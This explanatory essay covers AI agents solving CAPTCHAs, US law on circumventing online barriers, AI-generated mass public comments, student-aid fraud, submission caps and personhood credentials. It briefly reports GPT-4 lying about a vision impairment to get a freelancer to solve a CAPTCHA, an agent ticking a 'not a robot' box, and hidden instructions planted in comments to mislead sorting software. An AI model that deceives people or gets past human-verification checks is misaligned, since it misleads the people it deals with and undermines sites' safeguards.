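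People fail these tests too. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which used 20 types of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and the best AI agent 40%. A year later, Opus 4.6 came close to that human rate on plain pages in HLL, though the puzzles there are different. In *COGNITION* (December 2025), a range of models averaged 42.3% success on the first try. They were reliable at recognizing objects but poor at exact positions, order and counting. Distorted text is now harder for people than for software. In a 2023 study, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs and reported human accuracy of 50% to 84%, against more than 99% for the best programs.

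There are fewer results from live websites. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues built a program that solved all the picture challenges it met from reCAPTCHA v2, an older Google test still in wide use. It needed about as many challenges to pass as human users did. In July 2025 a user watched OpenAI's ChatGPT agent tick Cloudflare's verification box for him. The agent wrote in its running commentary that this step was necessary to prove it was not a bot.

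A CAPTCHA gives a site little protection even against a program that passes only 24% of the time. Sites let visitors try again because people fail too, and such a program has about a 56% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

A CAPTCHA also never proved that the visitor was the person who solved it. Companies have long hired people to solve CAPTCHAs for customers, charging about a dollar per thousand when researchers studied the market in 2010. In 2023 testers working with OpenAI had GPT-4 ask a freelance worker to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

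### People who cannot do the puzzle

GPT-4's lie was plausible because many people cannot see the puzzles. A screen reader, the software that reads web pages aloud to blind people, cannot describe a distorted picture without giving away the answer. The main international standard for web accessibility therefore exempts CAPTCHAs from the usual requirement for a full text description and instead requires a version that uses another sense, usually hearing. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither the visual nor the audio version. Bigham and Cavender tested more than 150 people in 2009 and found the audio versions harder and slower than the visual ones for both blind and sighted people.

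The audio version has also been easy for software to pass. In 2017, software built by University of Maryland researchers passed Google's audio challenges 85% of the time. Keeping the audio easy for blind customers therefore leaves a site open to any program that uses that version, while making it harder shuts out more of those customers.

Risk scoring spares most visitors the puzzle, but it can count against people who use a computer in an unusual way, such as those who navigate by keyboard and may never move a pointer. For them, an AI agent that gets past the check does the same job as a sighted friend helping them.

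### Does the barrier have to work?

Several US laws make people liable for getting past barriers such as CAPTCHAs. If AI can pass most CAPTCHAs, it matters whether those laws protect only barriers that work.

The U.S. Congress' *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order of its queue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law. According to its summary, *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*, the ban also covers reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it or should have known about it. The law applies to events at venues with more than 200 seats. A control does not have to be hard to beat, so a CAPTCHA that cheap software can solve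 still counts. But the act does not define "circumvent", so a visitor who solves a CAPTCHA can argue that she passed the test rather than circumvented it.

The FTC has rarely used the law. In January 2021 it settled with three New York ticket brokers for $31 million in penalties, most of which it suspended because they could not pay. Its August 2025 suit against Key Investment Group, a Maryland reseller, was only the second enforcement action in nearly a decade, according to the National Consumers League. A month later the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits.

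In the Maryland case, the FTC alleges that the company bought 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert through 49 accounts, when the limit was six per customer. The resellers replied that they had not used bots. The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026) reports that on April 28 Judge George Levi Russell III let the suit proceed, ruling that the BOTS Act also covers people who evade ticket limits without automation. He left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned the tactics. He also rejected an argument that the act is unconstitutionally vague, according to *Dismissal Denied In FTC Suit Over Alleged Violations Of Ticketmaster Purchase Limits* (Mealey's, 2026). The resellers have a constitutional challenge of their own pending.

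Copyright law bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. The statute defines this phrase by how a measure works rather than how strong it is. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor needs information or a process authorized by the copyright owner to gain access. In 2000 a New York federal court rejected an argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California federal court found that a CAPTCHA on a ticket site probably qualified, treating the site's own pages as the protected works. But in December 2025 a New York judge held that a file asking web crawlers to stay away does not control access, any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

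The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, bans access to a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the user is authorized to do. American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* explains that an employer's written policy, rather than a password, often determined whether use was lawful or criminal. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021 but did not settle whether a limit on access must be technical. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a company's access by letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that this was true even where users had willingly shared their passwords. A claim based on a CAPTCHA on a public page is weaker, because the same court suggested in 2022 that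 a page open to everyone has no access restriction to bypass.

A site's terms of use are a contract, so they need no barrier at all.

| Law | What the site needs | Must the barrier be hard to beat? |
|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act | A control that enforces ticket limits or queue order | No |
| Copyright law | A control on access to a protected work | No, but a mere request is not enough |
| CFAA | A limit on access, such as a password or, for private accounts, a letter | No |
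| Terms of use | The visitor's agreement | No barrier needed |

As AI gets better at solving CAPTCHAs, sites will have to rely more on the law and less on the test. A reseller who works through thousands of false accounts is hard to find and sue. A customer who sends an AI agent into her own account is easier to sue, because the site already has her name, address and card number.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

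Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued in November 2025. Its complaint argued that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity responded by comparing the agent to hired help, saying that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive.

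On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered the agent off Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The Ninth Circuit paused her order within days and threw it out on August 4.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" enters a computer without permission, and the appeals court took that to mean a person. It reasoned that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the customer had accessed Amazon with its help and Perplexity had not. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the technical facts behind this conclusion. The Assistant takes pictures of the page on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.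 The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges also worried Amazon's theory could turn ordinary customers into criminals. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it rested partly on the chance that the Assistant would miss the best price. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

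The court treated the software as its user's tool, as the drafters of the electronic contract laws had done. But its reasoning depends on the route the data takes. If an agent runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop from there, the maker may be the one who "accessed" the shop, even though the customer gave the same permission and instruction. Few customers would know whether their agent works this way.

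The preliminary ruling, under the CFAA and its California counterpart, left contract and tort claims open, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms. Amazon invoked those terms on September 20, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with the activity of its own servers. If Amazon can prove that those servers contact its store directly, the August ruling loses its factual basis.

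Amazon's case against Muse mixes strong arguments with weak ones. It argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. If Amazon is right about either point, customers have reason to worry too, because Amazon cannot protect their accounts if it cannot tell an agent from a thief. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized pages. That objection mainly protects its own sales, and customers who shop by hand are already free to ignore recommendations. The restaurant comparison is also loose, since Muse users already have Amazon accounts and could place the orders themselves.

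In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says people would risk liability for ordinary browsing if every site could turn its preferences into legal barriers. He also says site operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

### One ticket, one customer, one agent

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to buy one concert ticket when the limit is six. The agent ticks a box marked "I am not a robot". The statement is true of the woman buying the ticket but false of the software that ticked the box.

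Read literally, the BOTS Act may cover her, because it bans circumventing the control rather than buying too many tickets, and the seller uses the box to enforce its limit. She can answer, with good reason, that an agent buying one ticket in her own name defeats nothing the limit protects. Russell's ruling helps her a little, because it treats evasion of the limit as the offence and automation as irrelevant. A bill before the U.S. Congress would weaken her answer by banning the use of an application that "performs automated tasks" to buy tickets in circumvention of a seller's posted order rules. A seller might then try to catch her by posting a rule that only humans may join the queue.

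The seller's best reply is that agents can be unfair to the other people in the queue. The seller cannot tell her agent from one of 5,000 that a reseller runs, and if a concert sells out in minutes, customers with fast agents will get tickets before customers who type. The seller could remove the advantage of speed by drawing lots among everyone who signs up in the first day, but it would need some way to limit each person to one entry, such as a credential that proves its holder is a distinct human being.

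### Replacing the test

A site can charge a small fee for each request, or make each visitor's computer do a short calculation, known as *proof of work*. At half a cent a request, a spammer who wants to post a million messages has to pay $5,000, while a reseller who expects to make $200 on a ticket will hardly notice the fee. These methods therefore suit features such as comment forms, where each act is worth little to an abuser. They do not show that a human is present, but they do not require blind visitors to solve a puzzle. A fee is hardest on people with little money or no bank card, and a calculation is hardest on people with old phones.

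*Device attestation* is cryptographic confirmation from the maker of a phone or computer that a request comes from a genuine device. Apple and Cloudflare have used it since 2022 to spare iPhone owners many CAPTCHAs. An AI agent running on its owner's genuine laptop could pass the check, and so could a reseller with a roomful of phones, so it limits abuse mainly because each extra device costs money. It also lets a few manufacturers decide which devices pass. Google dropped a proposal for a similar check in web browsers in 2023 after critics objected to that power.

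Signed agent traffic suits delegation better than CAPTCHAs do. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request with a cryptographic key, so the site can check which operator sent it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this by linking the agent to a customer and controlling the payment. Google's reCAPTCHA now sorts agents by the identity they declare and scores their apparent intent.

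Xu and colleagues object that such systems verify whose credential is being used but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent is using it. That matters little to a shop such as Amazon, which needs to know whose order it is and who is responsible for a mistake. It could learn both from a signature linked to the customer.

The larger obstacle is that agents have little reason to sign their traffic, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon, for example, has asked Meta both to operate openly and to take Amazon out of Muse. Sites would probably see more signed traffic if signed agents were allowed to do what their customers may do by hand, up to the same limits.

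Xu and colleagues propose the reverse of a CAPTCHA, a test that admits AI agents and keeps people out. Their aCAPTCHA gives the visitor three passages of several hundred words, one at a time, each with a question to answer within 15 seconds. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, kept within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions and typically answered in about 7 seconds, but wrong answers ended some sessions early. The researchers calculate from known reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds for an average passage, but they did not test any people. A person might be faster by skimming for the answer or pasting the passage into a chatbot.

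The test could suit the few sites meant only for AI agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. It would not help a ticket seller, because the woman's agent and the reseller's 5,000 agents could all pass.

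## Public comments, student aid and other rules that count people

Some rules state a limit per person, such as six tickets for each customer. Many procedures have no written limit because participating used to take each person some time. Someone who disliked a proposed regulation might write to the agency once, and a student could attend only so many courses in a term. Officials could therefore treat many letters as a sign that many people cared, and a college could assume that each enrolment came from a person who meant to study.

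AI can make a submission an unreliable sign of a person's effort, even if it impersonates nobody. Suppose that 10,000 real people each agree to send a letter by clicking a button, and an AI system writes a different letter for each of them. An official who receives these careful letters will probably conclude that 10,000 people sat down to write, when each of them spent a few seconds.

### What agencies must do with a comment

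Before a US agency makes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires it to publish a proposal and let "interested persons" send in "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant points and explain its final rule. If it ignores a comment that raises a significant issue, a court may strike the rule down. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sets out these duties.

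Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. An agency needs to give a proper answer to one letter that finds an error in its cost estimate, but it can deal in one paragraph with ten thousand postcards that say "I oppose this".

Marcum and Paine counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. The increase came from a few proposals that drew very large organized responses, not from agencies opening more proposals to comment. Proposals that draw such responses are becoming more common.

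### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The proposed repeal drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*, or about 49 cents each. The money went to marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). On the other side, one college student in California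 apparently filed about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Neither campaign needed a language model, so AI did not create this problem. But the 2017 comments were crude. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the Administrative Conference who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, described them as form comments containing little beyond "pro" or "con". They did harm mainly through their number, which often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for useful comments.

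### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 messages opposing them. Agenda items usually draw a handful of messages. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the messages to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

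The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and two confirmed their messages while three knew nothing about them. The replies prove that some messages were false, but five are too few to show roughly how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The newspaper could not establish how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 genuine replies would be a response rate of about 4%.

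Agency insiders told the newspaper that the messages almost certainly influenced the vote. The result would have been reversed if two members had switched sides. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any penalties on gas appliances, so the board might have rejected the plan even without the emails.

In March 2026 campaigners demanded an investigation of another effort that they said had used residents' identities without consent (CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign*, 2026). California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign the same month (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). Officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments against renewable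 energy (SEJ, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, 2026). Some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-written comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire (*AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026).

AI has not flooded every proceeding with comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used a commercial detector to check 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, and the detector classified 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-written. Both proceedings covered technical matters and mainly attracted companies and trade groups, so the result doesn't show what happens when somebody organizes a mass campaign.

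A comment count can be inflated without AI, or even without any comments. In July 2026 the press reported nearly half a million comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants. The office had posted 164,654, about a third of the advertised total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that the website's form asked how many people an attached file represented and added whatever number the sender typed, up to 999,999, to the count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on another proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The agency that runs the website removed the question in September.

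### Whether the numbers matter

Richard Pierce, another senior fellow of the Administrative Conference, argues that the number of comments for or against a rule cannot measure public opinion and should not affect the decision. Agencies need evidence and analysis, and a bare statement of support contains neither. If Pierce is right, an agency that receives a million fake postcards has to sort through them but does not lose anything it should have used.

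Nina Mendelson, also a senior fellow, agrees that rulemaking is "not a plebiscite" but thinks ordinary people's views are often relevant. Many statutes require agencies to weigh values as well as technical facts, such as how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to the dignity of someone in a wheelchair. Mendelson sees a large number of comments as a "yellow flag" that should prompt an agency to find out why people object. In the early 2000s the US Coast Guard planned live-fire practice zones in the Great Lakes but later dropped the plan. Mendelson argues that it would have learned of the public's opposition earlier if it had seriously sought comments.

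Research has not settled how much comments change rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes competing findings and reports that regulators stress the substance of a comment. But May points out that both sides in the net neutrality fight spent heavily on generating large numbers of comments, which suggests they thought the numbers mattered.

How much the number of comments matters probably depends on who decides. A federal agency has to defend its reasons in court, where a count is little help. The Los Angeles board has both elected and appointed members, and the elected ones have good reason to care how many residents are angry. Such a board is also easy to mislead because it normally hears from so few people.

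Fake comments may also lead officials to suspect every large response and discount the residents who did write. Analysts already treat varied wording as a sign of different authors. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* examined about 51,000 comments on the grants proposal and found that 94% opposed it and only 16% were form letters, from which it concluded that the opposition was mostly grassroots. That is a sensible reading, but it becomes less safe as campaigns use AI to write a unique letter for each name, which also gets around the software that agencies use to group identical comments.

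Even if Pierce is right about numbers, AI can make comments harder to answer. The old mass comments were easy to answer because they contained no arguments. A language model can write thousands of comments with different technical objections, complete with data and citations, and the agency must answer any that raise a significant issue. An opponent could use this to delay a rule, or to make it more likely that the agency overlooks something a court later considers important.

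### What 10,000 comments cost

These figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale. For each comment, a model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes 400 words, or about 600 tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words by which companies price their models. The model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a plausible price for a strong commercial model. Agency staff spend five minutes on each comment and cost $60 an hour.

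| Task, for 10,000 comments | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | 30 minutes each at $20 an hour | $100,000 |
| AI writes them | 10 million tokens read, 6 million written | $200 |
| Staff read them | 833 hours at $60 an hour | $50,000 |
| AI sorts them | 16 million tokens read, 1 million written | $105 |

When people wrote their own comments, they spent twice as much as the agency did. With AI, the sender spends $200 and the agency spends $50,000, or 250 times as much. One employee would need about 21 weeks to read all the comments. If staff read twice as fast, the agency would still spend 125 times as much as the sender.

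The sender also has to submit the comments, and getting past 10,000 CAPTCHAs would add $10 at the price human solvers charged in 2010. At the 2017 industry group's price, 10,000 fake comments would have cost about $4,900, so the saving since then is smaller than the table suggests. The larger change is that the $200 buys 10,000 different arguments. If one comment in a hundred raises a new technical point that takes three hours to answer, the replies cost the agency another $18,000.

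### Students who do not exist

Criminals also steal student grants by using names that don't represent a real person's effort. Americans apply for federal student grants and loans on a form called the FAFSA. A fraudster fills it in under a stolen or invented identity, applies to a community college that admits nearly everyone, and enrols in online courses. The college takes its tuition out of the aid and pays the rest to the student for living costs. If the grant is $3,600 a term and tuition is $600, the fraudster receives $3,000 for each name.

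Colleges expect students to take part in their courses before they receive aid. When courses met in person, a fraudster could enrol only in those he could attend himself. Online teaching removed the need to turn up, and AI can now submit enough coursework under fifty names to make every one look like an active student until the aid arrives. Officials call these enrolments "ghost students".

Fake students take places from real ones. At one California college district, a 50-person online class filled instantly and had a waiting list of 100, but only six of the students were real, according to the California Globe, a conservative news site. That is probably an extreme case. Campus Reform's *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud* reports that federal investigators found nearly $90 million in aid had gone to fraudsters, including over $30 million to dead people and more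 than $40 million to bots posing as students.

The U.S. Department of Education resumed flagging suspected identity fraud in student aid applications in March 2025. A nationwide check that June flagged nearly 150,000 applications, and by August officials expected to flag about 300,000 for the autumn term, according to Diya TV. In December the department said it had prevented $1 billion in fraud since January.

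Since April 2026, software has screened every applicant for federal student aid as they fill in the form. Applicants it flags as high-risk must show a government identity document and pass a live camera check (Bloomberg Government, *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool*, 2026). The department's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement* credits the software with stopping more than $100 million in fraud by June. That month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to make such screening compulsory.

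These figures come from the department's own press releases, which also attack the previous administration. The $1 billion is money that was not paid out, and an applicant who never completes an identity check may be a fraudster or an 18-year-old without a driving licence who gave up. If one in twenty of the 300,000 flagged applicants was genuine, the check created an extra obstacle for 15,000 students. The department's case would be stronger if it published how many flagged applicants later proved to be real.

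The camera check has the same weaknesses as the selfie checks at banks, so colleges must keep their own controls, as Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) notes. Still, identity checks fit student aid well. The government has to know whom it is paying, so an honest applicant gives up little by proving who she is, while someone commenting on a regulation would give up more.

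### Letting AI read what AI writes

Agencies could use AI to sort comments, which at the prices above would cost less than writing them. The federal Head Start office, which funds preschool programmes, has published code that uses language models to analyse comments on a 2024 proposal, according to the references in *DOCKET* (2026), a paper that tests AI-assisted feedback on regulations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using software to group comments by issue, flag near-duplicates from a single source, and assign each kind of comment a weight that the agency discloses.

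This suits the legal duty, because an agency must answer each issue raised, not each comment. If 10,000 comments raise 40 issues, staff have 40 answers to write. The risk is greatest for an issue that only one person raises. Software that overlooks 2% of important comments will almost never miss an issue that ten people raise in different words, but it will miss one in fifty of those raised once. A sender can also hide instructions in a comment to make the software misread it.

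Staff could check the software by reading a random sample of the comments it set aside. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former officials that courts may overturn rules made with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that agencies will find decisions made with AI harder to explain. An agency could more easily defend itself if it kept a record of how it sorted each comment.

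Reading a sample of comments cannot replace reading them all. A random 400 out of 10,000 would show the share opposed to a rule to within about five percentage points, but an issue raised in only one comment would have just a 4% chance of being in the sample. The sample also measures opposition among comments rather than people, so the result is worth little if one person wrote half of them.

### Fees and caps

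A fee of $1 a comment would restore some of the lost cost, raising the total for the 10,000 comments from $200 to $10,200. The broadband industry paid millions in 2017, so a fee high enough to stop it would also keep most individuals from commenting. Charging people to address their government is hard to justify, and charging students who apply for aid makes no sense.

Another approach is to limit how much each person may submit. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, is testing this. Its monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the new policy, explains that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators stepped in only when someone went well above it. This limit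 had been a hidden assumption until October 1, when arXiv replaced it with a written rule of two submissions per person a month.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Growth at the average rate of the previous two years would have produced about 41,500, so the cap did not visibly reduce the total. One month is a short test, and the total might have been higher without the cap. But a cap affects only people who would have exceeded it, and cannot stop growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

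The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time moderators have, and that it penalizes researchers who use AI to do more good work. In *Journals should cap each author's submissions*, Lindebaum (2026) favours caps because nobody can enforce a ban on AI-written papers. A cap does not require anyone to guess who wrote the text.

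arXiv can easily enforce a cap on submissions because scientists want credit and submit under their own names. People who submit public comments get no credit, so a campaign would respond to a limit of one comment per name by using more names. Caps work better where an official can tell people apart. In the US lottery for skilled-worker visas, several employers could enter the same worker, and each entry improved that worker's chances. In 2024 the immigration service began to draw workers, identified by passport, instead of entries. Entries fell from about 781,000 to about 480,000 in a year, though the service's simultaneous pursuit of fraud may explain part of the fall.

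### What anonymity protects

A cap on comments per person would therefore require every commenter to prove who they are. Regulations.gov only checks that commenters are human, using tools such as reCAPTCHA, and lets them comment without giving a name. The Administrative Conference distinguished such checks from forcing people to prove their identities.

Some of the most useful comments may depend on anonymity. A nurse can describe how her hospital evades a safety rule without losing her job. In 2026 the Census Bureau proposed leaving undocumented immigrants out of the count that divides seats in Congress, and an immigrant without legal status can respond without telling the government where she lives. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. That decision did not concern comments to agencies, but requiring commenters to prove their identity would raise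 a similar objection.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. As Mendelson notes, a comment about disabled access carries more weight if it comes from a wheelchair user, and an agency cannot confirm that a stranger is one. People whose names a campaign has stolen need a remedy too. The Administrative Conference recommended in 2021 that agencies let them ask for the false comment to be anonymized or removed, even after the deadline, but most will never learn that the comment exists.

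Agencies could make identity checks optional. They would consider every argument, whoever sent it, but report separately how many comments came from people who had proved that they were real. A board member who wants to know how many residents object would use only the verified count, and the nurse could still send her evidence without a name. The verified count would not be a poll, because it would leave out people who have no documents or distrust the check. It would not measure effort either, since a verified resident can send a letter that AI wrote in seconds. But each verified resident would count only once, and the immigrant could be counted too if a credential proved that she was a distinct person without naming her.

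## Credentials that prove a person is real

An immigrant who comments anonymously on a census proposal needs to prove only that she is one person who has not commented before. A bank needs to know who its customer is, and an online wine shop needs to know that its customer is an adult. A passport proves all of this at once but reveals more than the census agency or the wine shop needs, whereas digital credentials can prove each fact separately.

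### Four kinds of proof

An *identity credential*, such as a mobile driver's licence, shows who its holder is. An *attribute credential* shows a single fact about the holder, such as being over 18. A *personhood credential* shows that the holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. *Content provenance* applies to files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a picture came from and how it was edited.

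| Fact | Identity credential | Attribute credential | Personhood credential | Content provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a human at all | Yes, when the issuer checked | Yes, when the issuer checked | Yes, when the issuer checked | No |
| Which human it is | Yes | No | No | Only if a named person signed the file |
| The human is present now | No | No | No | No |
| The human intends the act, or judges for herself | No | No | No | No |
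| Each act stands for one person's effort | Can limit each person to one act | No | Can limit each person to one act, without a name | No |

The limits in the last row are based on the number of people, not their effort. A credential shows only that something used a cryptographic key, so it does not prove that a person is present or has made a decision. The key is usually stored on the holder's phone and, as with electronic signatures, a thief or an AI agent that can unlock the phone can use it.

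*29. EUDIW hoists a red flag* (Mayo, 2026) makes this criticism of the EU's planned digital identity wallet, asking whether Europe has built "merely a document wallet". The criticism is fair, but the credential still makes fraud harder. A thief with a phone and its PIN can pose only as the phone's owner, whereas a criminal with face-swapping software can pose as anyone whose passport scan he has bought.

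A provenance record can support a disputed recording by showing which device made it. But anyone can strip the record from a file, and a camera will attach a genuine record to a picture of a screen playing a deepfake. Provenance also doesn't detect deception that involves no fake content. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network of accounts that uses AI to pick out and repost real people's messages in support of a political cause.

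### From enrolment to proof

Most systems follow the same four steps.

1. The issuer, such as a state's motor vehicle office, checks the person once.
2. Her phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The issuer signs a statement that links the public key to facts about her.
3. When a website asks for proof, it sends a random number, which her phone signs with the private key. The website tests the issuer's signature on the statement and the phone's signature on the number. A copied credential is useless without the private key, and a recording of an earlier session fails because the number is new each time.
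4. The phone reveals only the facts that the website needs.

The fourth step is *selective disclosure*. On a mobile driver's licence, the issuer signs a list of short codes, each computed from one fact, such as the name, the birth date or "over 18". The phone reveals "over 18: yes", and the website computes the code for that fact and checks that it is on the signed list. The issuer mixes a random number into each code, because otherwise the website could discover the hidden birth date by trying all 36,500 or so dates in the past century.

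This method hides the other facts, but the signed list looks the same every time, so two websites that compare records can tell that they have the same customer. Issuers can prevent this by giving each phone a batch of single-use copies. A more thorough solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Denmark's new identity app uses one to show that its user is over a certain age, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity*.

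### One woman, two websites and a second account

A personhood credential also has to stop one person from registering twice at a website that does not know her name. It does this with a pseudonym that depends on both the person and the website.

Suppose a province issues personhood credentials and a woman called Ines enrols. An official checks her identity card and records that its number has been used for enrolment. Her phone picks a secret number, 4. It raises 10 to that power, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder, 18. The province adds 18 to a public list of keys but never learns the 4.

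Every website has its own number. The phone raises that number to the power of Ines's secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. The result is her pseudonym on that website.

| Ines's attempt | What her phone calculates | What the website does |
|---|---|---|
| An account at a forum, whose number is 7 | 7⁴ = 2,401, remainder 9 | Has no account 9, so it accepts her |
| An account at a ticket shop, whose number is 11 | 11⁴ = 14,641, remainder 13 | Has no account 13, so it accepts her |
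| A second account at the forum, with a new email address | 7⁴ = 2,401, remainder 9 | Already has account 9, so it refuses |

The forum and the shop cannot tell that pseudonyms 9 and 13 belong to the same woman. If the forum bans account 9, she cannot come back under another name, but her account at the ticket shop is unaffected. She also cannot make up a pseudonym for the forum, because her phone must prove that it was derived from a secret that matches one of the keys on the province's list.

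A simpler proof, that she knows the secret behind key 18, shows how this works. Her phone picks a random number, 9, and sends the remainder of 10⁹, which is 20. The website replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone answers 9 + 3 × 4 = 21. The website calculates the remainders of 10²¹ and of 20 × 18³. Both are 7, so it accepts. It cannot work out the 4 from the 21 without the random number, which the phone does not send. Someone without the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but not to all of them. The full version also hides which key on the list is hers, and proves that the same secret produced the pseudonym.

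With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 22 possibilities. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find it. If a person or an AI system discovered one, issuers would have to replace every credential.

### The 2024 proposal

Adler, Hitzig and their co-authors, who came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and civil society groups, base their argument on two limits of AI. It cannot pass for a person offline, and it cannot break strong cryptography. If people can obtain a credential only through an offline step, and nobody can forge it, an AI acting alone should therefore be unable to get one, even if it talks like a person.

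The proposal requires each issuer to give a person at most one credential, and to make them renew it or prove again that it is theirs. It also requires that nobody be able to trace what the person does with the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

An issuer can find out whether someone has already enrolled by checking an existing document, comparing biometrics, or relying on people who vouch for one another. Vouching works well for showing that a person exists, but someone with two separate circles of friends may be able to enrol twice.

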